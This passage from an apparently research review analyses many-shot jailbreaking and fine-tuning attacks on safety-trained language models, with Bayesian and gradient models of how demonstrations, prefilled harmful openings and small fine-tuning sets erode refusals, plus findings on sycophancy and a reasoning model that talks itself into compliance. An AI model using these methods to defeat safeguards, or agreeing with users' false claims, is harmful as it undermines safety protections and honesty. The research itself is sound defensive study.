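where $P$ is the probability of complying, $N_h$ the number of harmful demonstrations and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. If $\beta_2$ is negative, harmless demonstrations protect the model, and if it is positive, they help the attack. The last column below converts the coefficient into the effect of adding 31 harmless demonstrations to a prompt that had none.

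| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | $\beta_2$ | Odds of complying multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

Harmless demonstrations halve the odds of compliance in Gemma, nearly halve them in Llama, and have little effect in the other two models. In Llama they can more than offset the harmful demonstrations, so that it complies less often than with no demonstrations at all. Llama complied with 33.8 per cent of the harmful questions when the prompt had no demonstrations, and with about 23 per cent when it had 16 harmful demonstrations and 48 harmless ones. When the demonstrations were in random order, it complied with 16 per cent.

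This is hard to reconcile with the view that a prompt is a short training run. On that view, the implicit steps on harmless examples would have to strengthen refusal for all the steps together to favor it. But measurements in *Jailbreak to Protect* indicate that real gradient steps on harmless examples tend to weaken refusal in safety-trained models. Harmless examples therefore seem to strengthen refusal when they are in the prompt but weaken it when the model trains on them. Neither study compared the two effects directly, which would require using the same examples in both roles with the same model.

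Dai and Patel also found that a model can copy the form of the demonstrations without copying their compliance. When every demonstrated answer began with the word "Answer", Llama began 87 per cent of its refusals that way too. Llama's compliance changed considerably with the harmful share of the prompt, but its use of the opening hardly changed. Gemma almost never used a demonstrated opening when it refused. In Llama, the power law for written answers may therefore partly measure how well the model has learned the style of those answers, which is the ambiguity in Anil and colleagues' curves.

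How harmless demonstrations affect a model depends on its training. Dai and Patel repeated the experiment on OLMo 3.1 32B at successive stages. After supervised fine-tuning alone, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so 31 harmless demonstrations raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38 per cent. After preference optimisation it was −0.011, indistinguishable from zero, and it remained so through reinforcement learning. In this model, harmless examples in the prompt detectably weakened refusal only before preference optimisation, much as harmless fine-tuning data can.

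## The Bayesian alternative: training sets expectations, prompts supply evidence

The main rival to the gradient account is the Bayesian account, which treats a prompt as evidence rather than as a brief period of training. On this account, a model leaves pretraining with many hypotheses about what kind of text it might be reading, and each demonstration in the prompt makes some of them more plausible and others less. If a model starts to answer harmful requests after many demonstrations, the Bayesian explanation is that it could already answer them, and the demonstrations raised the probability it assigns to continuing a text in which such requests get answers.

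### Odds and evidence

Suppose the bookshop's conversation belongs to one of two kinds of text. In kind $H$, the assistant gives away the ending in 80 per cent of exchanges, and in kind $R$ it does so in 20 per cent. The prior odds are the probability of $H$ divided by the probability of $R$ before the model has read any demonstrations. The likelihood of a demonstration is its probability under a given hypothesis. A spoiler has a likelihood of 0.8 under $H$ and 0.2 under $R$, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' theorem gives the odds after the demonstrations $D$, called the posterior odds:

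$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid R)}$$

If the demonstrations are independent once we know the kind of text, their likelihood ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each spoiler adds the same amount, $\log 4\approx1.39$, to the log-odds of $H$.

### Inferring a hidden task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that a network trained to predict the next token learns to do something like this because documents are coherent over long stretches. A biography stays a biography throughout, so a model predicts it better if it works out early what it is reading. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that the model has to infer a latent concept. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian,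 and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. Biographies usually move from a name to a nationality, so a model that recognises the pattern continues with "Polish".

The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how plausible the prompt makes each one:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

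As examples accumulate, nearly all the probability moves to one concept, and the model behaves as if it had learned the task. The Stanford AI Lab describes this as locating a concept, which suggests that the model already had it.

However, a list of examples is an unusual document. Real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is improbable whatever the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's best guess still becomes the right one if each example reveals more about the concept than the joins obscure. The proof assumes that the concept appeared in the pretraining data, that each concept generates text through a simple random process called a hidden Markov model, and that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly. The last two assumptions are false of real language models.

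They also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, learned from examples in their prompts. LSTMs have no attention layers, so they couldn't have been using the attention-based gradient step that von Oswald and colleagues constructed. But larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, and a theory that describes only the data can't explain that difference.

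### A different way to unify the three stages

The Bayesian account gives pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting different roles, whereas the four-premise argument treats them as the same process on different timescales. Pretraining builds the hypotheses, including what each one implies about the next token. Fine-tuning changes their prior probabilities, and a prompt supplies evidence. A jailbreak and a fine-tuning attack can have the same result because both raise the posterior odds of a compliant assistant. The jailbreak does this with evidence that outweighs the prior, while the fine-tuning attack changes the prior itself. The initial probability of such an assistant depends on the pretraining data.

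The Bayesian account explains jailbreaks that contain no demonstrations more naturally than the gradient account does. The murderer's letter to his lawyer contains no examples, but it is good evidence that the text is fiction, and murderers in fiction confess. The drawback is that one can describe any successful jailbreak as strong evidence after the fact.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, apply the same idea to fine-tuning. They found in a simplified setting that improving a model on the fine-tuning tasks weakened its other abilities. They hypothesise that a model infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks it covered. If so, an ability that seems lost may only be less likely to appear. In support of this, they recovered behaviours that fine-tuning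 had suppressed: in-context learning after instruction tuning, reasoning after fine-tuning on code, and harmful content after safety training in ChatGPT.

### What safety training buys

Suppose the prior odds of $H$ are 1 to 1,000,000 and each demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 4. Ten demonstrations multiply the odds by $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$, which makes the two hypotheses about equally probable. If safety training lowers the prior odds another thousandfold, the attacker needs only about five more demonstrations to offset this, since $4^5=1{,}024$.

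| Demonstrations | Probability of $H$ before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 8 | 6% | 0.007% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 94% | 2% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 52% |

Training that makes each demonstration weaker evidence is far more effective. Cutting the likelihood ratio from 4 to 2 raises the number of demonstrations the attack needs from 10 to 20. At a ratio of 1.1 the attack needs 145, and at a ratio of 1 it never works.

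The simplest version of the account predicts much faster change than real attacks produce. In the table, the probability of $H$ rises from 6 to 94 per cent within four demonstrations, but in Anil and colleagues' tests on Claude 2.0, harmful answers were still becoming more common after 128. Averaging over many questions, each with its own prior, would smooth the curve somewhat. Demonstrations also probably repeat one another, so the fiftieth is weaker evidence than the first.

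### A Bayesian law for the learning curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the account into a formula that competes directly with the power law for many-shot prompts. For two hypotheses, the probability of the next demonstrated response after $n$ demonstrations is a weighted average of what the two predict:

$$p(n)=w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)P^-,\qquad \frac{w_n}{1-w_n}=\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

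Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses, and $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of the response under each. The weight $w_n$ is the posterior probability of the first hypothesis. The coefficient $K$ scales how much each demonstration counts, with $K=1$ meaning one full update. With the numbers above ($P^+=0.8$, $P^-=0.2$, prior odds of one in a million and $K=1$), $p$ is 0.2 without demonstrations, 0.51 after ten, and close to 0.8 after twenty. If $K$ is 0.1, $p$ takes a hundred demonstrations to reach 0.51. The derivation assumes that all the demonstrations are identical, which is not true of real prompts.

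Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on the type of artificial data Xie and colleagues used, with five hidden processes, and fitted four formulas to the resulting curves. They also tested seven Gemma and Llama models on reasoning questions, personality questions and a many-shot jailbreaking dataset. The table gives each formula's error as a fraction of the average measured probability.

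| Formula | Toy models, whole curve | Toy models, predicted from the first 5% | Gemma and Llama, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

The Bayesian law describes complete curves no better than the other laws do, but it extrapolates better, with an error about a fifth lower than the power law's. This advantage depends on a simplification that reduces the number of quantities to fit. The full version, which allows every pair of hypotheses its own likelihood, had the worst extrapolation error of all, at 0.1820. The advantage may therefore come as much from having few quantities to fit as from Bayes' theorem. On the real models, most differences between formulas were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues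 say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

The law is useful in practice because its quantities can be interpreted. For example, the five processes were equally common in the toy data, and the fitted priors were roughly equal too. Researchers can therefore use the law to study what later training changes.

In one experiment, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the toy models on text from only one of the five processes. After a certain amount of training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that process, and this took more training in larger models. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior much more than the fitted likelihoods, as the Bayesian account of safety training predicts. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities that the models gave to text from the other four processes when the prompt came from those processes, so it had damaged the models'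 knowledge of them.

Direct preference optimisation changed this knowledge more than supervised fine-tuning did. It also made the models worse at the process it was supposed to favour, probably because it rewards only the difference between the better and worse responses. All four formulas fitted worse as this training went on. The claim that later training changes only the prior is therefore an approximation that holds for light training.

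Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has only been pretrained, with its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model had lower fitted priors for harmful answers and for three undesirable personalities, but with enough demonstrations the posterior still approached its maximum. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of the tasks, perhaps because it used so little computation compared with pretraining. Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training raises the intercept without changing the exponent supports the same conclusion. But describing this as a change in the prior assumes that the Bayesian law is the right formula, and formulas without a prior fit these models about equally well.

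### Adding a prompt to a steering vector

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. To find a suitable vector, researchers average a layer's activations over texts that show some trait, do the same for texts that show its opposite, and subtract. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined steering with many-shot prompting. They propose that the log-odds of a trait $c$ against its absence $c'$ are

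$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the prompt. The term $b$ is the prior, $m$ is the strength of steering, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The other symbols are constants to fit.

The steering term comes from assuming that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations $v$, written $w\cdot v$, plus a constant. Adding $m$ times a vector $d$ to $v$ then changes the log-odds by $m\,(w\cdot d)$. Because this shift doesn't depend on the prompt, Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change of prior.

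The evidence term is not purely Bayesian, because the rate at which each additional demonstration counts for less comes from an observed curve, not from Bayes' theorem. Independent demonstrations would contribute evidence in proportion to their number, $N$. Bigelow and colleagues discount them because earlier work had found power laws. If the negative log-likelihood of the $n$-th demonstrated answer falls as $An^{-\alpha}$, the values for the first $N$ answers sum to about $\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}$, which is their evidence term.

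This discount makes safety training much more valuable. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a first demonstration that multiplies the odds by 4, $N$ demonstrations multiply them by $4^{\sqrt N}$. Overcoming prior odds of one in a million now takes 100 demonstrations instead of 10, and one in a billion takes 225 instead of 15. So if safety training lowers the prior odds from one in a million to one in a billion, the attacker needs 125 extra demonstrations instead of five.

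Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using yes-or-no questions about five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic ones, and two that reject morality or meaning. For each persona, they measured the average probability of the matching answer at 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, up to 128 demonstrations. They fitted the four constants to the results from some steering strengths and predicted the rest, with a correlation of 0.98 between predictions and measurements. They also used the formula to predict how many demonstrations would make the persona's answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-70B, though that model needed only a few demonstrations.

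A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because the measured probabilities run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and any smooth curve that rises in about the right place will correlate strongly with them. Each measurement is also an average over 100 prompts, which hides differences between prompts. The correct prediction that the effects of prompting and steering add in log-odds is more informative, since the two interventions could easily have interfered with each other. However, this prediction holds only for moderate steering. With stronger steering, the answers approached an even split between yes and no, however many demonstrations the prompt contained.

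### From yes or no to open-ended answers

The persona's answer is "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model can't succeed by repeating one word. Researchers can also read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output. But the formula equates the probability of an answer with the probability of the persona, and for longer answers the two can differ, as when Llama copied the openings of demonstrated answers but still refused in Dai and Patel's tests. A long answer can also begin by complying and end by refusing, which a choice between two words can't represent.

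Bigelow and colleagues tried one task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news. The correlation was 0.96, though learning took many more demonstrations. So the formula isn't limited to two words, but the answer is still one label from a known list.

Later work by some of the same researchers is more cautious about free text. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had a model read stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and steering shifted them in predictable directions. But they found it hard to model directly how evidence accumulates, because that depends so much on the particular text. A prompt of harmful demonstrations is more regular than a story, so a formula for it may still be possible. For now, the persona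 results support the shape of the curve when a model chooses between short answers. A developer can't use them to predict how many demonstrations it will take before a model writes a page of harmful instructions.

### What would contradict the account

In its exact form, the account makes a testable prediction about examples whose order carries no information. The model's current prediction must equal its future prediction, averaged over the examples it predicts will come next. This is called the martingale property. If a model now gives a spoiler a 30 per cent chance, that chance can't rise to 40 per cent when averaged over the model's own predictions of the next exchange, because the model should then have given 40 per cent already. *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models to suggest priors for statistical models, cites work from the same year by Falck, Wang and Holmes. They found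 that language models violated this property and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That counts against exact inference over independent examples. It is weaker evidence against a looser version, in which models only approximate Bayesian updating or use order as evidence. Xie and colleagues' toy models were also sensitive to the order of examples, and they were trained on documents in which order mattered. A model that predicts that texts will change character partway through should likewise give more weight to recent demonstrations, as most of the models in Dai and Patel's tests did.

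But such adjustments can fit almost any result. Harmless demonstrations lowered harmful compliance in Llama and Gemma and slightly raised it in GPT-OSS-20B. We could explain the decrease by assuming that harmless exchanges are more common in texts with a cautious assistant, and the increase by assuming that they mainly show that the assistant does as it is told. In each case we would be choosing the likelihoods to fit the result. A real test would estimate the likelihoods from some prompts, or from the pretraining data, and use them to predict the effect of other prompts before anyone measured it.

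Ackerman and Panickssery's defence shows how hard it can be to test even a specific claim. Their fine-tuning flattened the curve for insults over 48 demonstrations. This could mean that it changed the likelihoods, which would contradict the idea that light training changes only the prior. It could also mean that the prior became very low, since a very low prior produces a flat curve at first. In the table above, the first ten demonstrations hardly moved the probability of $H$ when the prior was one in a billion. To distinguish a lower prior from weaker evidence, they would have to continue the attack until the curve either rose or stayed flat well past the point where it should have risen from a low prior.

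### Two learners with nearly the same curve

The Bayesian and gradient accounts can also predict almost the same results. Suppose a Bayesian learner doesn't know how often an assistant complies and considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally probable. After $n$ examples, all of them compliant, it gives the next compliant response a probability of

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

With noisy measurements, the Bayesian learner would be hard to distinguish from one that stores the log-odds of compliance as a single number and takes a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 after each example. Both start at a compliance probability of 0.5. After ten compliant examples, the Bayesian learner is at 0.917 and the gradient learner at 0.906. After a hundred, both are at 0.990. In both, the negative log-likelihood eventually falls in proportion to $1/n$, which is a power law.

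More careful tests could distinguish the gradient learner from the Bayesian. When its log-odds are 1, the gradient learner gives compliance a probability of 0.731. Its next prediction, averaged over the two possible next examples and weighted by its own probabilities, is 0.723. The Bayesian's average would exactly equal its current prediction, as the martingale test requires, so the gradient learner fails the test slightly. The order of mixed examples also affects the gradient learner but not this Bayesian. Real models are sensitive to order and apparently fail the martingale test, so they don't match the simplest Bayesian learner. These failures don't show that the models use gradient descent, because many other procedures would fail in the same way.

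The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is more favourable to the Bayesian account. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model could reverse a fact in its prompt but not one it had been fine-tuned on. This is hard to explain if prompting and fine-tuning are the same kind of training. In the Bayesian account, fine-tuning sets expectations and the prompt supplies evidence, so the difference is unsurprising, though the account doesn't predict it.

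### Why a good fit does not identify the parts

A formula that adds a prior to evidence describes what a model does with its input, but it doesn't imply that one component stores the prior and another weighs the evidence. The bookshop assistant's refusal number had two parts, and prompting changed one while retraining changed the other. Their effects would still have added up exactly in the log-odds.

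Steering experiments provide stronger evidence than curve fitting because they change the activations and measure the result. In the models that Bigelow and colleagues studied, steering usually worked well at only one layer or a few. This shows that activations in those layers can influence the answer, but not that the layers hold the model's prior. Under the formula, anything with a constant effect counts as a change of prior, which might include an instruction at the top of the prompt. In an exploratory test, Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained demonstrations. Similarity to the original vector dropped suddenly after the first demonstration, and the new vectors had weaker effects than the original at equal vector length. Prompting may therefore change more than the model's position along one fixed direction.

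*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measured something closer to the balance between training and prompt. At every layer, it also passed the fine-tuned model's activations through the corresponding layer of the pretrained model, and treated the difference between the two outputs as the contribution of fine-tuning. In Llama 2 and Gemma models, this contribution made up a smaller share of the model's activity as harmful demonstrations accumulated. In a separate test with another kind of attack, successful attacks had a lower share than failed ones in most of the models tested. These results fit the idea that evidence gradually outweighs a prior set by fine-tuning. But the share can fall either because the rest of the activity grows or because the prompt directly suppresses the effect of fine-tuning, so it can't distinguish an outweighed prior from a disabled one.

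Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, shows more directly how models handle evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, factual questions and a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt described its source as more accurate. When a user and an apparently credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. This is roughly how a Bayesian would treat testimony, though Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' theorem only as a standard for judging updates and don't assume that models follow it.

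They then set 1,000 of the several billion weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to zero, choosing those that contributed most to sycophantic answers. This also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. On questions that Llama initially got wrong, a correct claim from a reliable source had raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.14, but afterwards it raised them by only 2.86. The models could still learn arbitrary labels from eight or twelve demonstrations about as well as before. If a single component weighed all the evidence in a prompt, both abilities should have declined. At least some of the weights that make a model believe a claim are therefore not needed for learning from examples, even though the Bayesian account describes both as updating on evidence.

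## What fine-tuning attacks change

A fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights, so researchers can compare the model before and after it. If a many-shot jailbreak is a temporary version of the same process, the same examples should weaken refusals in both kinds of attack. Both exploit a weakness in how developers train models to refuse, but harmless examples appear to have opposite effects in a prompt and in training. Even two ways of changing the weights can damage a model very differently.

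### How little training it takes

In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on small sets of harmful requests with compliant answers. They then asked the models 330 other harmful questions and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

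| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (the same kind of data) | 23.9% | 12.1% |

The ten-example run on Llama took five gradient steps. The fine-tuning data in the last two rows contained no harmful examples, and the models in those tests started from rates between 0.3 and 5.5 per cent.

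Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful training examples lowered GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the 1.8 per cent before fine-tuning.

In another experiment, the models were fine-tuned on ten examples without any harmful content to adopt an obedient persona. When the prompt also invoked the persona, the rate of harmful answers reached 87.3 per cent in GPT-3.5 and 72.1 per cent in Llama. The same prompt had produced no harmful answers before the fine-tuning. The effects of prompting and fine-tuning can therefore combine, and testing each separately will not reveal this.

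In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such attacks work on small open models. They trained on four harmful examples per step, tested the model every five steps, and recorded when it first complied with 80 per cent of 60 harmful requests. Averaged over three runs, Gemma 2 2B took 10 steps, Llama 3.2 3B took 16.7 and Qwen 2.5 3B took 25. These averages correspond to between 40 and 100 examples.

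Qwen complied with 13 per cent of direct harmful requests before the attack, compared with 2 per cent for Llama and none for Gemma, yet it took the longest to stop refusing. A model's initial refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how much training the attack needs, much as the intercept of a many-shot attack doesn't determine its slope.

### The first few tokens

One explanation for the speed is that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, begin its responses with a refusal phrase, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. A pretrained model has already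 learned that people who apologise and decline don't usually go on to give instructions, so safety training can prevent most harmful answers by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

The weakness appears when the model doesn't write the opening itself. The safety-trained model gave a harmful completion 42.1 per cent of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 per cent of the time when given the first 40. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test, in which longer openings also made the attack more successful. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the safety-trained and pretrained models gave to each token of a harmful answer. These differed much more over the first few tokens than over the rest.

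A small calculation shows why such a model is easy to retrain. Suppose a spoiler in the bookshop is ten tokens long. Safety training has lowered the probability of the first token to 0.001 but left each of the others at 0.9, given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is

$$0.001\times0.9^9\approx0.0004$$

When gradient descent trains the model on this answer, it pushes up the score of each correct token with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. That strength is 0.999 for the first token and 0.1 for each of the others. Once the first token's probability also reaches 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$, even if training has changed nothing else.

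When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest for the first few tokens, and those tokens' probabilities changed most. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent at the start to 22.4 per cent after two steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

An intervention in the same paper gives better evidence than the timing. It repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and only weakly restrained the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate of harmful responses was 88.9 per cent without the penalty and 4.6 per cent with it. The penalty also helped when the training data was harmless. After fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, the rate was 23.4 per cent without it and 3.2 per cent with it, and the summaries were almost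 as good. Most of the damage therefore depends on changes to the opening tokens. This shows where in the response the damage occurs but not where in the network, since any of the model's layers could be responsible for a changed opening.

Qi and colleagues argue that shallow safety training underlies both prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks. This is also a unified explanation, but it differs from the four-premise argument because it only gives a common reason why the attacks succeed. The attacks could still exploit that shared weakness in different ways.

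Shallow training partly explains why fine-tuning attacks work, and it explains more of the success of attacks that supply or induce the opening of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues deepened the training of Llama-2-7B-Chat by teaching it to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time, down from 57.0 per cent. On one benchmark, the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent. Harmless fine-tuning also did less damage than before. But fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model, although less completely in several cases. If shallow training were the whole explanation, deeper training should have prevented this.

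Safety training can be deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference optimisation with a version that trains in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe response, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version.

### A wrapper around older abilities

The opening tokens explain how a few fine-tuning steps can change a model's answers, but not why those answers are competent. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning adds a small, localised change, which they call a wrapper, that alters what the model does with an ability but rarely removes the ability itself. If so, an attack only has to remove the wrapper.

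In one of their experiments, a small transformer learned in pretraining to count letters, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b* on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting the *a*s as before and adding one. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and damaged the new one.

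They also tested language models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one of these models wrote twists in 12 per cent of its stories, as did a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56 per cent for the first model and 31 per cent for the control, so the first model had evidently kept some of what it learned about twists in pretraining.

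The wrapper account is less secure for large models. These were small networks and narrow skills, none of them refusals, and higher learning rates sometimes changed the original ability as well. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, looked at safety training more directly, mainly in small models with artificial tasks but also in Llama 2 and Llama 3. Let $W$ be an MLP matrix before safety training, $\Delta W$ the change that safety training makes to it, and $a$ the vector that enters it. The matrix then produces

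$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa+\Delta W\,a$$

The second term was close to zero for harmless requests and large for harmful ones. Scaling $\Delta W$ beyond the size it had reached in training made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, so the term affects behaviour.

Successful jailbreaks produced vectors $a$ that resembled those of harmless requests, and the second term stayed small. Fine-tuning could also make that term small by shrinking $\Delta W$. Both attacks would then remove the same contribution to the output, but the jailbreak would leave the safety change intact without triggering it. That would explain why the model refuses again in a new conversation. Jain and colleagues tested neither many-shot prompts nor fine-tuning attacks, so this comparison is still a hypothesis.

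### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of harmless fine-tuning, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight safety-trained models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, but the mathematics problems raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end as much as 26 points apart.

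Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests even though its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a request is harmful. They fitted it to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests.

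The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the response begins. There, the median gap between harmful and harmless requests was 38 per cent of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals and 87 per cent in the other versions. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones. A probe can show what information the activations contain but not whether the model uses it. Still, the result makes forgetting an unlikely explanation.

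Harmless fine-tuning also seems to differ from many-shot jailbreaking. Chen and colleagues found that harmful demonstrations moved the activations at the question's last token into the region occupied by harmless prompts. Harmless fine-tuning preserved the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts at that token and weakened it only at later tokens. The two studies used different measures, so a proper comparison would apply the same probe to both kinds of attack.

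Several explanations remain for why harmless data affects refusals at all. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the most damaging harmless examples were those that resembled harmful ones in their activations or gradients. This could support the premise that fine-tuning attacks are gradient steps on "similar examples". But if "similar" means that two examples push the weights in the same direction, it is nearly true by definition that they have similar effects.

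*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the first steps on harmless data may not affect refusal at all, and that the damage comes from the curvature of the error as training continues. A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let $u$ matter for the new task and $s$ for safety, both starting at zero, and let the error be

$$L=-u+us$$

At the start, the gradient for $s$ equals $u$, which is zero, so the first step changes only $u$. This makes $u$ nonzero, so the next step lowers $s$ as well. With a learning rate of 0.1, $s$ is 0 after one step, −0.03 after three and −0.47 after ten.

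If this is right, a prompt that acted like one small gradient step on harmless examples would not affect refusals, while a real training run on those examples would weaken them. But *Jailbreak to Protect* found that in safety-trained models the gradient from harmless examples already points against the safety direction. The two papers' findings therefore conflict about the first step, which is the only step the simplest version of the gradient account covers.

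Models that reason at length before answering can also weaken their own refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examines s1.1-7B, a model that became much more compliant with harmful requests after harmless training in mathematical reasoning. As it reasoned about a harmful request, its activations moved sentence by sentence towards compliance and away from the direction associated with harm. In 102 cases, the researchers replaced a single sentence in which the model justified complying and kept the earlier reasoning fixed, to isolate that sentence's effect. Fine-tuning changes what the model writes, and that text then affects its answer as part of the context, so a failure that begins in the weights can depend on in-context effects.

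### Harmless examples in a prompt

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but harmless demonstrations in the prompt lowered harmful compliance in two of Dai and Patel's four models, Gemma 4 31B and Llama-3.1-8B. This contrast is evidence against the gradient account only if it doesn't come from differences in data or models.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model. Training on Alpaca, Dolly or a set of harmless programming tasks raised its compliance from 0.7 per cent to between 34 and 59 per cent, which multiplied the odds of compliance by roughly 70 to 200. In Dai and Patel's formula, adding 31 harmless demonstrations to a prompt multiplies the odds by 0.54.

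A difference between models can't explain this for Llama, but it might for Gemma, because the studies used different versions of Gemma and harmless training affects them unequally. Only 4 of Cao and colleagues' 15 fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B had weakened refusals. Training on the conversation summaries raised Llama-2's rate of harmful responses to 23.4 per cent but left an older Gemma model's rate at 2.0 per cent.

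Differences in the data are a more serious possibility. Dai and Patel mostly used general requests answered by a model whose refusals had been removed, while Cao and colleagues used existing instruction datasets. The choice of data matters, because training on school mathematics left Llama's refusals intact. Training Llama on Dai and Patel's examples might also leave its refusals intact, or even strengthen them.

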